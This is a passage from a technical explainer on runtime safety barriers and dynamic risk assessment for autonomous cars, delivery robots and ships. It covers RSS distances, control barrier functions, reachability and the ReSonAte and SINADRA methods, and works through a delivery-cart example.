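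The second is coverage, which means that every condition in which the complex function may operate needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the machine safe. The cart's designers would go through its speeds, loads and surfaces. If they found that the cart couldn't stop in time with a full load on a steep ramp, they would have to improve the brakes, lower the speed limit or forbid the ramp.

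Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone study at the German Aerospace Center in which a safety barrier enforces a geofence. If the drone crosses the boundary, the barrier ends the flight so that the drone cannot fly over a populated area. The operator can therefore assess the flight using the lower ground risk of empty countryside.

According to ASTM, developers can also upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This helps developers who retrain a model every month, but an upgrade can change how often the barrier has to act. If a new planner drives closer to people and triggers the backup ten times a day instead of once, a backup that fails on one demand in 10,000 will fail about every three years instead of every 27. Operators should count interventions after each update.

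### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Three methods of computing a safety condition are in wide use. The best known for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, points out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot rule out a collision, since any of them might swerve into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

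Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, lists the five principles behind it: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Each traffic situation then needs its own mathematical rule. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

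d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

or zero if the result is negative.

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, which is the automated one.
- v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's longest response time.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time.
- b_r is the braking rate that the rear car then applies.
- b_f is the hardest braking of which the front car is capable.

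With Hasuo's sample values (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s²) and both cars at 20 m/s, the required distance is 6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25 ≈ 34.1 m. If the gap is smaller, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is large enough again.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for the full response time while the front car brakes as hard as it can. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so only those two moments need checking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the rule with a theorem prover, both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other. RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous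 only if both distances are too small. Otherwise, a car could never overtake another in the next lane.

Hasuo's proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that without this assumption the formula can give a following distance too short to prevent a collision. Suppose the rear car approaches at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 17.6 m. Its calculation puts the rear car's stopping point behind the front car's, but the cars would collide before reaching those points. Their corrected formula gives 20.7 m. That such a simple case escaped notice suggests that outsiders should check even short proofs against the physics.

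### Control barrier functions

Switching to a backup is abrupt. With a control barrier function, a barrier can adjust commands gradually instead. Designers choose a function h of the machine's state that is at least zero in every safe state and negative in every other state. They then require that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a fixed positive number. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard overview, calls the result forward invariance: a machine that starts in the safe set stays in it, provided that it can always carry out a command that meets the condition.

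For the cart, let h be the distance to a stationary obstacle minus a margin of 0.5 m, and let α be 1 per second. As the cart drives towards the obstacle, h falls at the cart's speed, so the condition becomes

v ≤ d − 0.5

The cart may travel at no more than 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m from the obstacle, and no more than 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away.

A safety filter applies this condition to the planner's commands. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the filter picks the closest command to the planner's that meets the condition. At a distance of 1.5 m, the filter leaves a command of 0.8 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 1.4 m/s to 1 m/s. If the cart can also move sideways, and the planner commands 1.2 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s to the left, the filter reduces only the forward speed.

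If α is too high, the cart cannot brake hard enough to stay within the speed limit. With α at 2 per second, it could keep its top speed until it was 1.25 m from the obstacle. It would then have to slow down at 3 m/s², twice what its brakes can do, and since it needs 1.35 m to stop, it would hit the obstacle. With α at 1 per second, it never has to slow down at more than 1.5 m/s². In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address the general problem that the filter may find no command that satisfies both the safety condition and the limits of the motors and brakes. For machines with linear equations of motion, they provide tests that reveal such conflicts in advance.

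### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes all the states a machine could reach within a given time, under any commands and disturbances within stated limits. Engineers can also work backwards from a collision to find every state from which no command can prevent it. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set, so a barrier based on this set interferes as little as possible.

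For the cart heading straight at a stationary obstacle, the answer is simple enough to calculate by hand. These are the highest safe speeds with the same margin of 0.5 m and the reaction time of 0.4 s:

| Distance to obstacle | Limit from reachability | Limit from the barrier function (α = 1 per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s (top speed) | 1.5 m/s (top speed) |
| 1.5 m | 1.23 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
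| 1.0 m | 0.76 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.45 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

Reachability lets the cart drive faster, but a cart at this limit must immediately brake at full force. The barrier function slows it earlier and more gently, which pedestrians would probably prefer. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difference in industrial systems, where filters built on a precomputed safe set typically intervene only when the system reaches the edge of that set. The paper's filter turns such a set into a barrier function, so engineers can adjust how early it intervenes.

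The main obstacle to reachability analysis is the amount of computation it needs. A common method divides the range of each state variable into steps and calculates a value for every combination. With 100 steps per variable, the cart's distance and speed give 10,000 combinations. A cart that can turn needs four variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), which give 100 million. A single pedestrian adds two variables for position and two for velocity, raising the total to 10¹⁶. At a billion combinations a second, a computer would need almost four months to go through them once.

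Hobbs and colleagues note that such methods generally do not scale to complex machines and that the safe sets they yield may be much smaller than the largest possible one. Engineers can reduce the computation by simplifying the model or by simulating only the backup manoeuvre. Simulating only the backup manoeuvre restricts the system more, because the monitor will treat a state as unsafe if braking cannot prevent a collision, even if swerving could.

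### What simulated tests have measured

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured both the protection and the lost performance. They used a driving simulator, a learned driving model and a safety layer with a conventional lidar algorithm. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle there. They compared three versions:

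- the learned driver alone;
- an older design called Perception Simplex, which makes an emergency stop for any critical obstacle that the learned driver has missed;
- their new design, in which the safety layer also receives the lane markings detected by the learned model and only releases the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane.

Each version drove ten times towards an obstacle in its own lane and ten times past a harmless one close to the lane.

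| Version | Collisions with the obstacle in its lane | Routes completed past the harmless obstacle | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The older safety layer prevented every collision but stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine out of ten runs. The new one cut this to three in ten, though the car still took over 40% longer than without a safety layer. The researchers ended a run whenever the car stopped, but in practice some of these cars might have driven on after a pause. In another simulator, the safety layer gave the planner the obstacle's position so it could change the route, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

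The ten runs took place in clear daylight without other traffic. Even if ten independent runs produced no collisions, the true collision rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The case for the safety layer therefore depends mainly on its proof, which assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors.

The new design also lets the safety layer use a learned output, contrary to usual practice. Bansal and colleagues justify this by requiring that the output come from a function that neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. But lane detection and obstacle detection can still fail together under this condition, because they use the same camera and lidar, and low sun could cause errors in both. If the learned model misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane marking, the safety layer may treat an obstacle in the car's path as harmless.

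Bansal and colleagues accept a "marginally higher" risk in that case, but by their own formula it can be much higher. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle alone does so 90% of the time, and half of all lane errors mislead the safety layer. When both errors occur together, the risk is 20% with the older design, 56% with the new one and 92% without a safety layer. The new design may still be the better choice if the two errors rarely occur together, since drivers tend to switch off a system that keeps stopping unnecessarily.

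Other recent experiments suggest that barriers can protect without constantly interfering. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a barrier on a learned driving policy in changing traffic. The barrier cut collision rates sharply, even though the car often came closer to other vehicles than it did without the barrier. Apparently, the barrier intervened in dangerous approaches and allowed close but harmless ones.

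In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) let a mobile robot choose between several verified backup controllers depending on the situation. This gave the unverified controller more room before a backup had to take over. The robot remained safe when the researchers injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples was driving.

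### Where the guarantees end

A proof about the cart holds on the street only if the cart brakes as the equations assume. If wet leaves halve its braking to 0.75 m/s², the barrier function still allows 1.5 m/s at 2 m from an obstacle, but the cart needs 2.1 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 0.4 m/s. An 8% downhill slope has nearly the same effect, because gravity reduces the braking by 0.78 m/s².

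Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why a car's braking may differ from the value in the formula, including worn or overheated brakes, cold tyres, slopes, and curves, where turning uses some of the tyres' grip. The braking ability of the car in front is even harder to know, since its owner may have fitted better tyres. Using the worst value for everything is safe but impractical. If the designers set b_r to 1 m/s² to allow for ice, the following distance in the RSS example would grow from 34 m to 193 m, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

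Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small parts, such as dry level road, wet road and icy hill, each with its own values and its own proof. The car can then use a distance of 34 m on a dry road and a much larger one on ice. This shifts the uncertainty to whether the car correctly identifies which part it is in, but engineers can at least measure how often it misclassifies ice as dry road.

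A filter that keeps the cart 0.5 m from every detected obstacle can still let it hit a glass bus shelter that the scanner missed. The safety layer of Bansal and colleagues handles missed objects better than most because its lidar algorithm has a known detection limit. At a distance x, it is certain to detect obstacles at least k × x + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 m, it would be certain to detect a person lying on the road, 0.3 m tall, only within 10 m. To stop within that distance, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² could drive at no more than 10 m/s, even with an instant reaction. Designers could defend this speed limit, but many operators would find it too low.

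RSS also relies on other people to follow certain rules, and Hasuo acknowledges that human drivers may not. He adds that the principles still help decide who is liable after an accident. That helps manufacturers and insurers, but it does not protect a child who runs into the road. Uber's design relied on a similar assumption about jaywalkers before the Tempe crash. Schneider and colleagues also consider physical criteria such as RSS insufficient because they ignore how road users react to one another. Even when the distances are the same, a pedestrian who has made eye contact with a driver and stepped back from the kerb is much less likely to walk into the road than one looking at a phone.

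### When caution stops the robot

Designers can respond to all these gaps by adding larger margins, but if the margins grow too large, the robot will hardly move. Suppose ten people stand at random places within 10 m of the cart, the most its operating limits allow. At top speed, the cart needs a clear half-circle with a radius of 3.6 m, which is empty only about 52% of the time. At 0.5 m/s, it needs a radius of only 1.5 m, which is clear roughly 90% of the time, so here too the cart may arrive sooner by driving slowly.

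If a person walks straight up to the cart at 1.6 m/s, the barrier function above would require the cart to stop when they are 2.1 m away and then reverse as they come closer, perhaps into someone behind it. Designers usually have to make an exception and let the cart stand still, assuming that people can walk around it. That assumption is reasonable on a wide pavement but less so on a crossing.

A filter can also trap a robot even when no people are nearby. Suppose a bench stands between the cart and the customer's door, and the planner always commands the cart to drive straight towards the door. The filter slows the cart as it approaches the bench, and the cart stays stuck there indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points and shows that filters can also make a machine circle endlessly or keep drifting further away. The machine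 stays in its safe set the whole time, so a safety test would not reveal the problem.

Better planning solves some of these cases. *ScenePilot* (2026) points out that RSS distances are deliberately conservative and that a car may be able to steer around a collision that braking alone cannot prevent. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime barriers check only for collisions and local manoeuvres, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after a command. For the cart, this could mean rejecting a detour that avoids a crowd but would drain the battery halfway across a road.

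### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Barriers that limit speed and distance cannot detect whether a task is harmful. If a customer tells the cart to leave a parcel in front of a side door that is a fire exit, the cart may drive there slowly and touch nobody, but the parcel will block the exit. When people can give a robot any instruction in ordinary language, its designers cannot list every task beforehand or assess the risk of each one.

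They can write general rules instead and turn them into constraints on each plan. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) does this with a barrier called RoboGuard, for robots whose plans come from a large language model. On the cart, it might work like this:

1. The designers write a few general rules, such as "do not block emergency exits" and "cross roads only when it is safe".
2. A second language model, which the designers treat as trusted, applies these rules to a map of the surroundings. "Do not block emergency exits" becomes "never stop in area 7", because area 7 is in front of the fire exit.
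3. The model writes the constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule about roads might become "stay off the crossing until the light is green".
4. A conventional program compares the plan with the constraints and, if necessary, builds a plan that satisfies them. The cart would then wait for the green light and leave the parcel beside the exit.

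The last step is as reliable as other formal methods, because a program can check every action in the plan against every constraint. The second step is much less reliable. If the language model does not identify the side door as a fire exit, it writes no constraint for area 7, and the program approves the plan.

*Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) criticizes temporal logic for requiring people to list every possible safety condition. General rules reduce this work, because one rule about exits covers every building on the route, but someone still has to think of each rule. A rule about exits, for example, would not have stopped the warehouse robot in New Jersey from puncturing the can of bear repellent.

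Testers need to count both the unsafe plans that such a barrier lets through and the harmless ones it blocks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 instructions would lead to unsafe plans. A barrier that catches 98% of these lets one through, but if it also blocks 5% of the harmless plans, it refuses about 48 reasonable requests. The test instructions should include ordinary misunderstandings as well as obviously dangerous requests, because a customer who says "leave it by the door" probably doesn't know that the door is a fire exit. Some people will also deliberately word instructions to get around the rules, so the model that writes the constraints should not take instructions from users.

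## Estimating risk while the system runs

A runtime barrier checks the cart's commands against limits that the designers set beforehand, usually for the worst case. Such limits slightly reduce production in a robot cell, but on a street they can make the cart too slow to be worth using.

Suppose the delivery route is 600 m long and passes a school for 60 m. If the cart travels at 0.5 m/s everywhere, in case a child runs out, the trip takes 20 minutes. If it travels at 0.5 m/s past the school and 1.5 m/s elsewhere, the trip takes 8 minutes. The designers can set these speeds in advance from a map. But children also play in other streets, and the pavement outside the school is empty in August, so the cart could do better by estimating the risk as it travels, which is called dynamic risk assessment.

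Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. This claim is too strong for the cart, which can still deliver parcels at 0.5 m/s, but a car that always allowed for ice would need the 193 m gap calculated earlier. Schneider and colleagues add that such caution may not be safer, because human drivers often keep shorter distances than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires, so a car with fixed RSS settings may drive too cautiously for the traffic around it. They propose adjusting the settings to the current risk.

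The idea is older than autonomous machines. In the 1990s, British fire services used the term "dynamic risk assessment" for the judgements that officers make at a fire, where a floor can weaken while the crew is inside. An officer can recognise from experience a danger that is not listed on any form, whereas a machine needs a model built in advance.

### The loop of dynamic risk management

Schneider and his co-authors work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering. Their scheme, dynamic risk management, is a loop of four steps. On the cart, it might work like this:

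1. Monitor. The cart collects data on the people and weather around it and on its own condition, such as dirt on the scanner or the result of the last brake test.
2. Assess the risk of the situation. It estimates how likely someone is to step into its path if it carries on, and how badly it could hurt them.
3. Assess its own capabilities. It works out what it can still do reliably, such as stopping within 2.1 m on wet leaves.
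4. Plan. It chooses the fastest speed and route that keep the risk acceptable, then starts again.

The second and third steps are separate because the same fault can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. If the cart's left-hand camera fails, the cart can safely continue while there is a wall on its left, but it should slow down when the wall ends. Some information affects both steps. Fog shortens the distance at which the cart can detect people and also makes the situation riskier, so designers have to make sure the cart doesn't slow down twice for the same fog.

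To assess a situation, the software must choose which features to observe, predict how they will change over the next few seconds and rate the result. Like RSS, the simplest measures, such as the time until a collision at current speeds, fail to account for how people react to one another.

Fraunhofer IESE's approach is SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment). It uses a Bayesian network, a model of linked variables in which the probabilities of each variable's values depend on the variables that influence it. When the system observes some of the variables, it recalculates the probabilities of the rest. SINADRA's networks can include the road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and how people react to one another.

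For example, the cart's designers might assume that half of the people at the kerb have noticed the cart, and that 2% of those who have and 20% of those who haven't will step into its path. The cart cannot observe whether someone has noticed it, but its camera can detect a face turned towards it. Suppose it does so for 80% of the people who have noticed the cart and 10% of the others. Without camera data, the probability that a person steps out is 11%. It falls to 4% if the camera detects a face turned towards the cart and rises to about 17% if it doesn't. The cart could therefore pass a person at a higher speed if it detects their face turned towards it.

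Schneider and colleagues report a working prototype and a later application to a logistics system with several vehicles. They do not compare the risk estimates with accidents, so it is hard to tell how much better the method is than a simple time-to-collision measure.

### Certificates that machines exchange

A machine's capabilities may also depend on other machines. In farming, a baler can take control of the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it. The two often come from different manufacturers, and the baler's designers do not know how reliably any particular tractor prevents unwanted acceleration. The combination may therefore be unsafe even if each machine is safe on its own.

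Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, deal with this. Each machine carries a digital certificate that lists what it guarantees and what it needs from its partners in return. Experts or an authorised body check the argument behind each certificate before the machine goes on sale. When a farmer connects the machines, the tractor first works out which guarantees it can give, and the baler then works out its own from these. The baler's certificate might contain the following variants, with invented speeds:

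| What the baler receives | What the baler guarantees |
|---|---|
| The tractor guarantees no unwanted acceleration or steering, and a scanner reliably locates the row of cut hay | Safe automatic driving up to 12 km/h |
| The tractor gives the same guarantee, but the scanner gives none | Safe automatic speed control up to 6 km/h while the driver steers |
| The tractor gives no guarantee | No automatic driving |

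Someone has to be responsible for the combination, and in Schneider and colleagues' example it is the baler's manufacturer. The manufacturer analyses the hazards of the whole task, deals with causes inside the baler in the usual way, and turns causes outside it into demands on the tractor and the scanner.

The calculation during operation is simple true-or-false logic, so engineers can develop it to a high integrity level with ordinary methods. Its usefulness depends on manufacturers agreeing on a common format. It also helps only with other machines, so the cart could obtain a guarantee from a traffic light but not from a cyclist.

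### How ReSonAte updates a bow-tie

Researchers at Vanderbilt University developed *ReSonAte*, which turns the bow-tie diagram into a calculation that a vehicle can repeat many times a second. Engineers still draw the diagram beforehand. They then replace each fixed number with a function of the current state s, which consists of the faults present, the conditions outside and the outputs of the vehicle's monitors. The frequency of the central event is

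R_top(s) = sum over all threats t of R_t(s) × (1 − p₁(s)) × (1 − p₂(s)) × …

and the frequency of a consequence c is

R_c(s) = R_top(s) × (1 − q₁(s)) × (1 − q₂(s)) × …

- R_t(s) is how often threat t, one of the causes on the left of the diagram, occurs.
- Each p is the probability that a barrier between that threat and the central event works.
- Each q is the probability that a barrier between the central event and the consequence works.

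This is the formula from layers of protection analysis, with values that change during the journey. If the vehicle's current state is uncertain, the vehicle calculates the frequency for each possible state and weights each result by the probability of that state.

In this example, which uses invented figures, ten pedestrians and two cyclists enter the cart's path every hour. The camera model should slow the cart early. If the model fails, the cart approaches someone too fast. This is the central event, and once it occurs, only the scanner's protective stop can prevent a collision.

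| State | Camera model fails (pedestrians / cyclists) | Central events per hour | Scanner stop fails | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, dry | 2% / 5% | 10 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.0003 |
| Muddy lens, dry | 20% / 30% | 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 | 0.1% | 0.0026 |
| Muddy lens, heavy rain | 20% / 30% | 2.6 | 1% | 0.026 |

When a blur detector raises an alarm, the estimated collision rate rises from one in about 3,300 hours (0.0003 an hour) to one in 385 hours (0.0026 an hour). If the alarm is right only 90% of the time, the weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0.0026 + 0.1 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0024 an hour. Heavy rain on top of the mud raises the estimate to one collision in 38 hours. If the company has set a limit of 0.001 an hour, the cart should stop at the first alarm or slow down enough to bring the estimate below the limit.

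The formula assumes that barriers fail independently in any given state. This is a weaker assumption than independence overall, and it lets the formula handle the earlier problem of fog that blinds two sensors at once, provided that fog is one of the state's variables and the cart can detect it. Both failure probabilities then rise together, and the estimate is correct. If the state omits fog, the estimate is as wrong as the fixed one. The method also requires simple chains of events that branch or join only at the central event.

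The barrier probabilities come from simulation. Engineers set up scenes with a single threat, vary the conditions and count how often the central event follows. For each value of a condition, the estimated probability that the barrier works is

p = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of scenes with that value and k is the number of those in which the central event occurred. If the camera model failed in 9 of 48 scenes with a muddy lens, the estimate is 1 − 10/50 = 80%.

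Testing every combination of conditions would take too many scenes, so the researchers estimate the effect of each condition separately and combine the results. With m conditions, they multiply the barrier's probabilities of working under each one, then divide by its overall probability of working raised to the power m − 1. If the camera model works 90% of the time overall, 80% with a muddy lens and 85% in glare, the combined figure is 0.8 × 0.85 / 0.9, or about 76%. The formula assumes the conditions are independent. When they aren't, it can give impossible results, such as 102% if the same model works 97% of the time in daylight and 95% with a clean lens.

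### Simulated tests of ReSonAte

The main test used a car in the driving simulator CARLA. A learned driving controller was the first barrier against hitting pedestrians and other vehicles, and radar-based emergency braking was the second. The estimated probability that the first barrier would work depended on seven monitor outputs: a blur alarm and a blockage alarm for each of three cameras, and a score for how unfamiliar the images were. The probability for the second depended on rain and radar faults. The researchers ran 300 simulated scenarios to estimate how well the controller handled other vehicles, and used the same figures for pedestrians because it seemed to handle both about equally well.

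They then compared the estimates with the collisions in 608 simulated runs with varied weather and added blur, blockages and glare. Collisions were more frequent when the estimates were higher, though the method overestimated the rate once it predicted more than one collision a minute. The changing estimate also fit the collisions better than a single fixed rate did, with a log-likelihood (a measure of how well predictions fit the data) of −709.8, compared with −740.7 for the fixed rate. The difference of 30.9 is far too large to be chance if the runs were independent, but it means that the changing estimate made the outcome of an average run only about 5% more probable. The fixed rate had an advantage because the researchers calculated it afterwards from the same collisions.

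That rate was 0.829 collisions a minute, or one every 72 seconds. It is far too high for a car on the road, but it made the test possible by producing around 500 collisions to compare with the estimates. At 0.0003 collisions an hour, the cart would take about 1.7 million hours to produce as many. The test therefore supports the method for frequent failures in a simulator, and the researchers acknowledge that rare combinations of conditions would need a different way of choosing scenes.

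Each risk calculation took 0.3 ms, but the monitors that supply its inputs took far longer and raised the time for one cycle of the car's software from 0.024 s to 0.217 s. At 20 m/s, the car travels about 4.3 m per cycle instead of 0.5 m. Much of the extra load came from the monitor for unfamiliar images, so a practical version would probably run that monitor less often or on separate hardware.

A smaller test simulated an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. When one thruster's efficiency fell to 60%, the estimated probability of a collision rose to 25%, then fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. Such an estimate can confirm that a countermeasure has helped, but the researchers had not yet checked these probabilities against many simulated runs.

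### Risk models that guide ships

Ships have more time for such calculations than cars. Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, propose putting a risk model into the part of the control system that plans the voyage. They derive the model from STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands. Their example is an unmanned ship with a supervisor on shore:

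1. The hazard, that the ship fails to keep a safe distance from obstacles, becomes the end node of a Bayesian network.
2. An unsafe command, such as a new route that leads too close to an obstacle, becomes a node that feeds into it.
3. Each scenario behind the command becomes a further node. In one scenario, the software classifies an iceberg as a cargo ship and expects it to give way, so the network gets a node for obstacle classification.
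4. The causes of the scenario become input nodes, such as visibility, the type of obstacle and the reliability of the classifier.
5. Engineers fill in the probabilities and connect the inputs to sensors and databases.

Anyone can trace each node in the network back to the hazard analysis, which is an advantage over drawing a network from scratch. The control system could weigh the current risk against fuel and delay, or simulate several possible courses and compare their predicted risks.

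Utne and colleagues did not specify the probabilities in the network or validate it. They mention a simpler method that ships already use. Vessels that hold their position with thrusters, for example beside an oil platform, continuously calculate whether they could still hold it after any single failure in their thrusters or power supply. This calculation assumes static conditions and contains no probabilities, which may be one reason it reached commercial use first.

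Later studies developed and tested working controllers. Johansen and Utne (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, tested one that weighs risk against operating costs when it selects the ship's machinery, control mode and speed. Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, compared a controller of this kind with data from a crewed ship on two coastal routes and found similar speeds and manoeuvres. This is reassuring, but a controller that matches a crewed ship on normal voyages could still perform badly in an emergency.

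In *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* (2025), Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues used a real surface vehicle in the Trondheimsfjord to compare three measures of risk: expected economic loss, risk to an individual, and the probability of a hazardous event. The vehicle's planned path depended on which measure they used, because the measures can rank routes differently. For example, if one route has a 1% chance of scraping a buoy and another a 0.1% chance of hitting a kayak, the second has the lower probability of a hazardous event but the higher risk to people. According to Gezer and colleagues, whose own planner is described below, a review by Utne (2025), *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, found that the choice of measure is still an open question.

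The most detailed recent example is by Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*. Their software builds a branching tree of possible paths into a harbour. For points along each branch, a Bayesian network estimates how likely a collision or grounding would be if the ship arrived there at the predicted time and on that heading, and how severe. Each level of severity has a weight from 0 (negligible) to 256 (catastrophic). The average weight for each event, divided by 256, gives a score r between 0 and 1, and the software combines the two scores as

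r = 1 − (1 − r_collision) × (1 − r_grounding)

It rejects any path on which r exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point and otherwise balances distance, risk and sharp turns.

In a simulated entry to the Norwegian port of Kristiansund, one risk calculation took about 0.19 ms. The ship needed a new plan every 16.7 s, which left time for about 88,000 calculations, enough for a tree of roughly 1,640 points. A tree with twice as many points would need four times as many calculations. Because the software stores the probabilities at every point, a supervisor can check whether it avoided an area because of shallow water or another vessel. But the software does not apply the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, so it may pass another vessel on the forbidden side if the estimated risk there is low. It also assumes that other vessels keep their course and speed.

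### Guessed probabilities

The results of all these methods look precise but depend on expert guesses or simulation counts. Gezer and colleagues set the strengths of the links in their network themselves and did not calibrate the network against accidents. They use its values only to compare one position with another, so their limit of 0.15 does not mean that they accept a 15% chance of a catastrophic grounding.

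Relative risk estimates are often enough for choosing a route. If every probability is ten times too low, the safer of two routes will usually still have the lower risk score. But the estimates must be accurate in absolute terms for a limit at which the ship must stop, or for any claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

If a barrier works in every one of 300 simulated scenes, the formula above gives a failure probability of 1/302, or about 0.33%. The engineers would need almost 1,000 scenes without a failure to support the 0.1% in the cart example, and the simulator would have to reproduce whatever makes the real scanner fail.

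Proponents reply that users can improve the figures with operating data, and the bow-tie makes this easier. In 1,000 hours under good conditions, the cart would probably have about 300 central events and no collisions. The company could use those events to check the left half of the diagram within weeks, but the scanner's failure probability would remain uncertain for much longer.

### Hazards without a node

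A Bayesian network or a bow-tie contains only the hazards that someone put into it. The Tempe car's designers did not account for jaywalkers, so a risk model based on their analysis might well have shown a low risk until just before the crash. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, notes that a risk model often labels only some of a machine's possible states as safe or dangerous. Designers then have to decide how to treat the rest. If they let the machine enter every state that nobody has labelled dangerous, unlisted hazards go unnoticed, but the machine may hardly move if they restrict it to states known to be safe.

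Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are a partial remedy. In the Vanderbilt car, an unfamiliar image lowered the estimated probability that the learned controller would handle it, even if nobody had foreseen the cause. Such monitors don't help with a jaywalker, because a jaywalker looks like any other pedestrian.

### When a low estimate is wrong

Suppose mud covers the camera but the blur detector raises no alarm. The risk estimate stays at 0.0003 collisions an hour, and the cart keeps travelling at 1.5 m/s when it should slow down. Software that lets the cart drive faster when it estimates a low risk can therefore cause an injury, so it needs the same kind of evidence as any other safety function.

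Schneider and colleagues accept that parts of dynamic risk management may not reach a high integrity level, especially those that use artificial intelligence. They keep a simple, conventional barrier as the last layer of defence, as with learned perception.

This reply is sound, but it limits what the estimate can achieve. The cart can go no faster than the last barrier's worst-case settings allow, and if the estimate may relax those settings, the barrier no longer protects against a wrong estimate. A reasonable compromise is to let the estimate choose any speed up to 1.5 m/s while the scanner keeps the full protective zone for the cart's actual speed. A wrong estimate could still send the cart too fast past a van that hides a child, so the designers would want a fixed speed limit wherever something blocks the scanner's view. Most of the time saved on the 600 m route would remain, because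 most of the route is open pavement.

Adaptive limits are also harder to certify. An assessor can check a fixed limit of 0.5 m/s once, but the learned driver's barrier in the Vanderbilt car depends on six yes-or-no alarms, which give 64 combinations, not counting the score for unfamiliar images. Conditional certificates avoid much of this because experts approve every variant beforehand and the machine only selects one. For ships, Johansen and colleagues used a formal method to check their controller against safety and performance requirements. Such a check can show that a controller responds to its risk model as intended, but not that the model's probabilities are correct.

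Regulators would also have to convert their limits into ones that a machine can apply from minute to minute. Utne and colleagues cite the International Maritime Organization's proposed limit for new ships of one death a year per 10,000 crew members. Spread evenly over the year, that is about a one in 90 million chance of death per hour for each crew member, but a ship faces most of its risk in harbours and busy straits. An hourly limit low enough to prevent needless risks on the open sea could therefore keep the ship out of every port.

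### What the designers still decide in advance

Dynamic methods change fewer things during operation than their name suggests:

| Part of the assessment | Before operation | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and chains of events | Analysts list them | No change |
| Conditions that affect the risk | Designers choose them and fit the sensors | The system measures their current values |
| Probabilities | Engineers set the tables or functions | The system looks up or calculates the values for the current state |
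| Severity | Analysts set the levels and weights | ReSonAte keeps the severity of each event fixed, while the ship planner estimates how likely each level is |
| Acceptable risk | The company or regulator sets the limit | The system compares its estimate with the limit |
| Responses | Designers decide what the system may do | The system selects one |

Some of the fixed parts could change later. For example, the Vanderbilt researchers want to update barrier probabilities from operating data, though it is unclear who would check each update.

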